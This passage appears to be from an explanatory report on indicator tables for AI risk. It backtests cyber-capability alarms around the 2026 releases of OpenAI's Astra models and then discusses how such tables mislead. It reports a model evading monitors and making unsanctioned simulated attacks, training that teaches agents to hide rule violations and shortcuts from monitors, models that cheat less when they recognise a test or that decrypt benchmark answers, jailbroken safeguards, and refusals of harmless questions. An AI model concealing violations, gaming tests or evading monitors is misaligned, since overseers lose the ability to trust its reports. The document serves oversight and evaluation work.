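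On Zero Energy, the median cost of a success was $429 for GPT-6 Astra and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. These numbers don't belong on the same line as Bowley's because the ranges differ, but the models were doing a harder job for far less money. Cost is also useful for comparing models that succeed every time. The two Astra models have the same success rate, but the median cost of a success was 61% lower for GPT-6.2 Astra.

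### OpenAI's rating and safeguards

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model rated High needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one rated Critical needs them during development too. A model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a general goal.

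In February, OpenAI released the first model that it treated as High. On 7 August it said that it could not rule out Critical for a coming model, Astra (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). It confirmed the rating on 1 September (*Path to Astra*, 2026) and released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later. Both GPT-6.2 models, released in November, are also rated Critical. AISI thinks its Zero Energy results support the rating, particularly under the second condition.

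Whether a threshold triggers can depend on the choice of test. In another tester's paper, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 39% of challenges labelled Hard, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none labelled Elite. A threshold that required one Elite success would not have triggered when OpenAI released Astra, its first Critical model. Sol also did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, so the labels are an imperfect guide to which challenges are difficult for AI.

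For safeguards, OpenAI reported on 1 September that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol had been available since July and was below all three thresholds, but outsiders could not see this until its successor was about to replace it. They did have an earlier sign of weakness, because AISI's experts had defeated the safeguards of GPT-5.5, a model from the spring, in six hours (The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*).

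The refusal rate covers only one layer of protection. OpenAI also runs filters and monitors accounts, so 59% does not mean that two attackers in five would have succeeded. Other safeguard measures moved in the opposite direction. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's, and that Astra could sometimes evade internal monitors when testers told it to. In OpenAI's tests, Astra kept to its authorised limits better than Sol did. But in September the AI Security Institute found that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

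### Attacks on real targets

The row for real attacks would have triggered first. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a state-backed group had used Claude to do most of the work in an espionage campaign. At the time, no model could finish AISI's easier range. One case can't establish a trend, and the account came from the company whose model the attackers used.

A general rise took much longer to see. On 22 September Martin reported that attacks had not risen in line with the record number of software fixes. By 3 November experts had still not seen a matching rise in exploitation (Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later the NCSC announced "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks, which it said had begun in September (Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). These statements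 may all be true, because attackers can use AI more without attacking more often. But an owner who entered "no rise" in early November would have had to correct it within the month.

### When the alarms would have come

The table was supposed to warn of GPT-6 Astra's release on 3 September. The lead times below count back from that date.

| Measure | Easier to trigger | Main threshold | Harder to trigger |
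|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated networks | February or March: about six months | April: just under five months | 1 December: three months after the release |
| Cost per success | April: just under five months | May: under four months | 1 December: three months after |
| OpenAI's rating | February: over six months | 7 August: 27 days | 1 September: two days |
| Refusals | 1 September: two days | 1 September: two days | 1 September: two days |
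| Reported attacks | Before the record began: false alarm | November 2025: almost ten months | 24 November 2026: twelve weeks after |
| **Total** | 2 on time, 2 late, 1 false | 1 on time, 4 late | 5 late |

The false alarm occurs because hackers had used AI for small tasks for years. OpenAI had reported cases in February 2024, more than two years before the release, so that alarm would have been on permanently. The first on-time alarm in the same column depends on the generous assumptions that AISI rounded Opus 4.6's score up and had the result by 3 March.

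The easier thresholds did best. An occasional false alarm is acceptable under the error-cost rule if it leads only to extra testing. The harder thresholds were useless as warnings. Two of them depended on a cyber range that AISI had not finished building when the models it was meant to challenge were close to release.

All the alarms concern a single release, so these totals shouldn't be read as success rates. A row that triggered on a random day in the record would have had about a 31% chance of being on time. Five such rows would produce one or two on-time alarms by luck, and the main thresholds produced one. Hacking may also be an unusually easy danger to track, because testers can safely run a realistic break-in a dozen times and count the successes, which they can't do with an epidemic.

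### What the responses would have been

| Main threshold crossed | Planned response | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Reported attacks, November 2025 | Developers search their own records for similar misuse | Anthropic made the case public |
| Simulated networks, April | Testers build harder ranges, and developers begin work on stronger safeguards | AISI built harder ranges. OpenAI strengthened its cyber safeguards with each launch |
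| Cost, May | Governments tell likely targets to improve their defences | In June the Five Eyes intelligence alliance warned of major changes within months |
| OpenAI's rating, 7 August | Stop work on the model wherever security falls short | OpenAI paused such work on Astra |
| Refusals, 1 September | Delay release until the rate passes 90% | Astra had already passed it |

Developers' and governments' actions were mostly close to the plan. But the most expensive response, a two-week pause in some of OpenAI's frontier training, followed the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI had not paused training in this way after rating GPT-5.6 Sol as High. A near miss therefore seems to have prompted more caution than any of the leading indicators did.

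The break-in also changed how OpenAI handles alerts. In June its staff had let a test continue after an alarm. Under the rules in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use.

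At release, OpenAI restricted Astra's strongest cyber abilities to approved users, much as Anthropic later did by splitting Fable from Mythos. OpenAI acknowledged that the limits would also block some legitimate work on fixing vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Acting on an alarm can therefore do harm, since defenders who can't use the best model may leave flaws open to attackers who have found another model.

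The harder thresholds also led to action, but only after the release. On the day AISI published its December result, the NCSC called for a response in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). It wants organisations to reassess their resilience now, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). If Zero Energy had been ready in the spring, organisations might have had that advice before the first model able to beat Zero Energy went on sale.

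### The row that was missing

The NCSC attributed the autumn's rise in attacks largely to widely available hacking software combined with cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access to closed ones. Attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and the rise did not depend on the abilities that made Astra Critical. The table tracked the strongest closed models and had no row for open-weight ones.

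AISI had published a suitable measurement in July. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.2, trailed the leading closed models by four to seven months in hacking ability, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. A full-length run on a cyber range cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker open model. If the July gap held, an open-weight model would match the April version of Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. AISI warned against assuming the gap would hold, because open developers might not reproduce the spring's unusually large jump.

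An updated table for December 2026 might look like this:

| Measure | Latest reading | Trend | Next threshold | Action when crossed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's hardest range | 12 of 12 runs | Up from no completions of an easier range before April | First success against active defenders | Hold back general release until outsiders have tested the safeguards |
| Median cost per success | $168 | Down from $429 for the previous model | $50 | Recheck the estimated number of capable attackers |
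| OpenAI's rating | Critical | Up from High | None, because Critical is the top level | Define a higher level |
| Jailbreak attempts refused | 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra in September | Up from 59% | Under 90% | Restrict cyber access until fixed |
| Reported attacks | "Marked rise" since September | Up, but with no published count | First serious disruption of an essential service | Governments restrict access to the models involved |
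| Best open-weight model on The Last Ones | Similar to Opus 4.5 in July | Gap to closed models narrowing | First completion | Urgent warning to organisations with weak defences |

Several of these readings need work before anyone relies on them. The refusal rate is three months old and describes a model that OpenAI has since replaced. AISI's hardest range can't measure any further rise in the success rate. Its next version will test attacks from outside the network separately from attacks that start with a foothold inside it.

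The open-weight row allows the least time to act. Nobody can recall an open model once it is released, so the warning to weakly defended organisations has to go out when a closed model first finishes The Last Ones, before an open model does. The gap between the two is four to seven months, so organisations that need six months to prepare might run out of time even if they start on the day of the warning.

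## How a table misleads and how to check one

The cyber table in the backtest had a missing row, a stale reading and several late alarms, all easy to find from the record of 2026. Other faults are harder to notice because they make the readings look better than they should.

### Training against the measure

An indicator becomes unreliable once a developer trains models to improve it. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) considers an agent that is rewarded for completing its task and penalized whenever an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. Suppose success earns 10 points and a detected violation loses 20. An agent that obeys the rules succeeds 40% of the time, and one that breaks them succeeds 90% of the time. The monitor catches 90% of open violations but only 10% of concealed ones.

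| Behaviour | Average score per run |
|---|---|
| Obeys the rules | 0.4 × 10 = 4 |
| Breaks them openly | 0.9 × 10 − 0.9 × 20 = −9 |
| Breaks them and conceals it | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7 |

Training strengthens whichever behaviour scores highest, so this agent would learn to conceal its violations. If it started out breaking the rules openly in every run, detected violations would fall from 90% of runs to 10%. The row would show a large improvement, although the agent would still be breaking the rules in every run. Obeying the rules would score higher only if the monitor caught more than 25% of concealed violations.

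Something similar happened at Google when a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally covered the model's written reasoning in a small training run that was not part of any released model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the signs rose in proportion to the shortcuts, the number of unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the penalty could not apply to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before.

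A row that counted those words would have looked excellent. Google could see the problem because it also examined the solutions, and the two measures moved in opposite directions. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the run as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. People who build indicator tables can apply the same principle by keeping at least one measure of each danger out of training.

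If a developer trains twenty versions of a model and releases the one with the fewest detected violations, it is also selecting for concealment, even if it never trained on the violation count. Baum argues that rewarding results can encourage motivated reasoning even when nobody scores the reasoning, and that a better monitor helps, but the developer must keep improving it as models learn to evade it. Apollo Research has found models reasoning more about tests and oversight, and warns that this reasoning may not stay visible in what they write.

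### Models that recognise a test

Models can often detect when someone is testing them. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, June 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no such awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often said it was in a test.

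A common worry is that models behave better in tests than in real use. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) tested Claude Fable 5.2 in a scenario that tempted it to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. These experiments were quick and tentative, but they raise the possibility that Gray Swan's 4.1% cheating rate for Fable 5.2 is low partly because the model recognised the test.

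A false trend can also appear when newer models recognise more of the tests. Suppose a model cheats in 10% of the runs it takes to be real and never in those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 20% of the tests, its measured cheating rate is 8%. If its successor behaves the same way but recognises 80%, the measured rate is 2%. Cheating appears to have fallen by three quarters, although the rate in real use has not changed.

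A test can also make a model look less safe than it is in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' decisions in OpenAI's safety tests with comparable decisions in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for changed its performance, in one direction if the stated purpose was right and in the opposite direction if it was wrong. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model may also misbehave because it realises that a simulation has no real consequences. Recognising a test can inflate capability scores too. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that the model sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers.

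An owner therefore can't correct a reading by assuming that models always look safer in tests than they are. The table needs a measure of how much behaviour changes, and published figures often don't include one. Anthropic's reviewers judged that awareness of the test had shaped a real choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the system card gives little or no information about the direction or size of the effect. A model that became more careful in all those cases would get the same 43% as one that became more reckless.

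Testers can measure how awareness of a test changes a model's behavior by running each scenario with and without signs of a test, or by comparing tests with real use, as OpenAI has begun to do. However, removing signs of a test from the prompt doesn't stop a model from suspecting one for other reasons. Comparisons with real use work only for situations that come up often, and few users give a model a realistic chance to sabotage its developer. Researchers can also alter a model's internal activity so that it acts as if it were dealing with real users, but outside testers usually lack the access this requires. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) calls awareness of tests "the blind spot of any behavioral instrument", and its method measures the problem without removing it.

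### The ceiling and the floor

Most tests measure a model's best or average performance and show little about how often it fails at something easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times.

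The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Kelly and colleagues then calculated how often a model would get all four variants in a group right four times running, which takes 16 correct answers. The same five models averaged about 86% on this stricter measure. Small differences between models also grew. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind when every answer had to be right, partly because Opus refused some harmless questions.

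A model that is right 97% of the time would get 16 answers in a row right only 61% of the time if its mistakes were random. The real figure is higher because mistakes cluster on particular questions. Across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and half from questions that it got right only on some tries.

The exam exaggerates how often models fail in ordinary use, because it includes only questions that some model had already got wrong. Most of the wrong answers came from misreading pictures. People answered the original question in each group correctly 91% of the time, which is lower than the best models' overall score. The results are therefore poor evidence that AI is less dependable than people, but good evidence that a single average can hide inconsistency.

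The floor matters most in an indicator table's safeguard rows, because a monitor has to work every time. Kelly and colleagues also found that longer reasoning mostly raises the floor. Gemini 4 Carbon's consistency score was 63% at low effort and 81% at high effort, while its chance of getting at least one right answer in a group stayed close to 100%. A developer that tested an AI monitor at high effort and then ran it at low effort to save money could lose a lot of reliability without any change in the ceiling.

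The table can show both how often the model succeeds at least once in several tries and how often it succeeds every time. Repeated runs take more compute, and by the 3/n rule, ruling out rare failures requires a very large number of them. Even then, an attacker who searches for the monitor's weak points may find one that random cases missed.

### Dangers without a row

A table can be accurate in every row and still omit a serious risk. *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) identifies two such omissions in Anthropic's first safety framework, which defined a catastrophe as devastation "directly caused by an AI model". Several models could each stay below the danger level but exceed it together, for instance if an attacker used different models for different parts of a plan. AI could also contribute indirectly, by setting off an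 arms race that makes war more likely. A table with a separate set of rows for each model would miss both risks.

A table may lack a row because nobody has invented the test for it. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control over what it writes in its reasoning than any other current model, but nobody knew this at its release because the benchmark for it did not exist. Such control may allow a model to keep evidence from a monitor that reads its reasoning.

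A table's owner can look for missing rows by keeping a log of incidents and test results that no existing row would have picked up. If the log keeps growing, the table is incomplete. This works only for dangers that first appear on a small scale, and some may not.

In *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé distinguish risk, where people can estimate how likely and how severe a harm is, from uncertainty, where they can't reliably estimate one or both. For example, a government may know that AI can help with some hacking tasks without knowing how much it will increase attacks across the economy. Waiting for conclusive evidence could mean acting too late, so they want policymakers to concentrate less on predicting harms and more on resilience, which means reducing vulnerabilities, limiting how far harm spreads, and keeping the ability to adapt.

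Building resilience is a good way to handle risks that the table has no row for. A hospital that can treat patients without its computers has some protection whether a criminal, a rogue agent or a faulty update took them down, and nobody has to foresee which. But governments can't strengthen everything at once and can't afford to keep some precautions up indefinitely, so they still need signals to decide what to protect first and when to move to emergency measures. A closed model completing a difficult cyber range for the first time is one such signal, even though nobody can turn it into a probability of disaster.

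The US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks. Carpenter (2026) proposes in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* that it run the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. An insurer's estimate for a rare event can be wrong for decades before anyone finds out, but the exercise would make insurers write down what they think would break and how much it would cost.

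A table can also include rows for resilience, such as how many hours a hospital can run without its network, or how long a power company takes to restore its systems from backups. Drills can measure both without a forecast of AI progress. These rows are least useful for harms that allow no recovery.

### Calm tables and constant alarms

Good readings can lead people to stop looking for problems. In April 2010, executives visited the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury that made anyone miss work. The well blew out that evening, killing 11 people. As at Texas City, the good injury record had almost nothing to do with the danger.

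A reassuring table can also lead people to check less, which makes the next table look more reassuring. If inspectors find one fault per hundred hours and a regulator halves their hours because the plant looks safe, they will find half as many faults, and the plant will look even safer. The same would happen if an AI developer reviewed fewer test logs after a quarter in which it found few problems. According to Kasirzadeh, safety frameworks that leave their highest levels undefined also give false comfort, because they imply that safeguards can always keep up with capability.

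A good reading is a warning sign if staff are putting less effort into looking for problems, so the table should also show that effort, for example as the number of logs reviewed. Some checks should continue at a fixed rate however good the readings are. This is difficult because managers have to keep funding checks that find nothing, possibly for years.

Too many alarms leave people too little time to assess each one properly. Before an explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, in July 1994, two operators faced 275 alarms in 11 minutes, according to Britain's Health and Safety Executive. The important alarms were lost among the rest.

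Most alerts from an AI monitor can be false, even if the monitor is accurate, because dangerous actions are rare. Suppose agents take a million actions a day, of which 10 are dangerous. A monitor that catches 9 of the 10 and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless actions will produce about 1,000 false alerts a day. Fewer than 1% of its alerts are real, so a reviewer who dismissed them all would be right more than 99% of the time.

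A second monitor can reduce the load. If it keeps 90% of the real alerts and only 1% of the false ones, the reviewers get about 8 real alerts and 10 false ones, which they can examine carefully. That assumes the two monitors make independent mistakes, which is unlikely if the developer built both on the same model. The developer can also add known dangerous cases to the reviewers' queue and record how many they catch. These drills show whether reviewers still take alerts seriously, but if there are too many, reviewers would learn to assume that every alert is a drill.

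### What a table does well

These failures are reasons to check a table, but most of them would be worse without one. People who rely on general impressions can also mistake a concealed problem for a solved one, and they leave no record in which anyone could find the mistake.

Writing expectations down in advance lets people compare them with what happened. The forecasters could see how much they had overestimated AI's help to novices in the laboratory. Without a recorded forecast, many of them would probably have remembered expecting something closer to the result.

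A table also shows trends and combinations that can't be seen in a single reading. Chan and colleagues argue that their metrics for automated research, though all imperfect, can make up for each other's weaknesses. If AI takes part in more high-stakes decisions while defects in its work also increase, that is more worrying than either change alone. They suggest that companies share the most sensitive metrics only with auditors or governments, which would let outsiders check figures that a company won't publish.

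Publication doesn't force a company to act, but it lets outsiders notice what is missing and makes inaction harder to explain. cheema could ask Anthropic what effect test awareness had because the company had published how common it was in several models. Cheng pointed out in November that Anthropic's public list of safety goals included none for alignment. If a published goal has a date, critics can also ask on that date whether the company has met it.

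### Ten questions to ask about a table

It is best to start with the row that matters most to the decision and ask for the evidence behind its reading.

| Question | What a bad answer looks like |
|---|---|
| Which step of which harm does this row measure? | "It tracks safety in general" |
| Has anyone trained models on this measure, or used it to choose between versions? | "Yes, and the score has improved a lot", with no separate measure to confirm it |
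| How differently does the model behave when it suspects a test? | A count of how often it mentions tests, with nothing about the effect |
| How does the model do at its best and at its worst? | One average from a single try |
| Which recent incidents would no row have caught? | "None", from someone who has not looked |
| Where did the threshold come from? | It sits just above the latest model's score, and nobody can say what danger it represents |
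| Will there be time to respond after the alert? | "We will start work on safeguards when the alert comes" |
| Who can check the reading and overrule a decision to release? | Only people who want the release |
| What did earlier versions of the table show? | The company has replaced the old readings and thresholds without keeping a record |
| Which checks continue when every reading is good, and who tests the response to alarms? | Staff look less when things are quiet, and nobody has run a drill |
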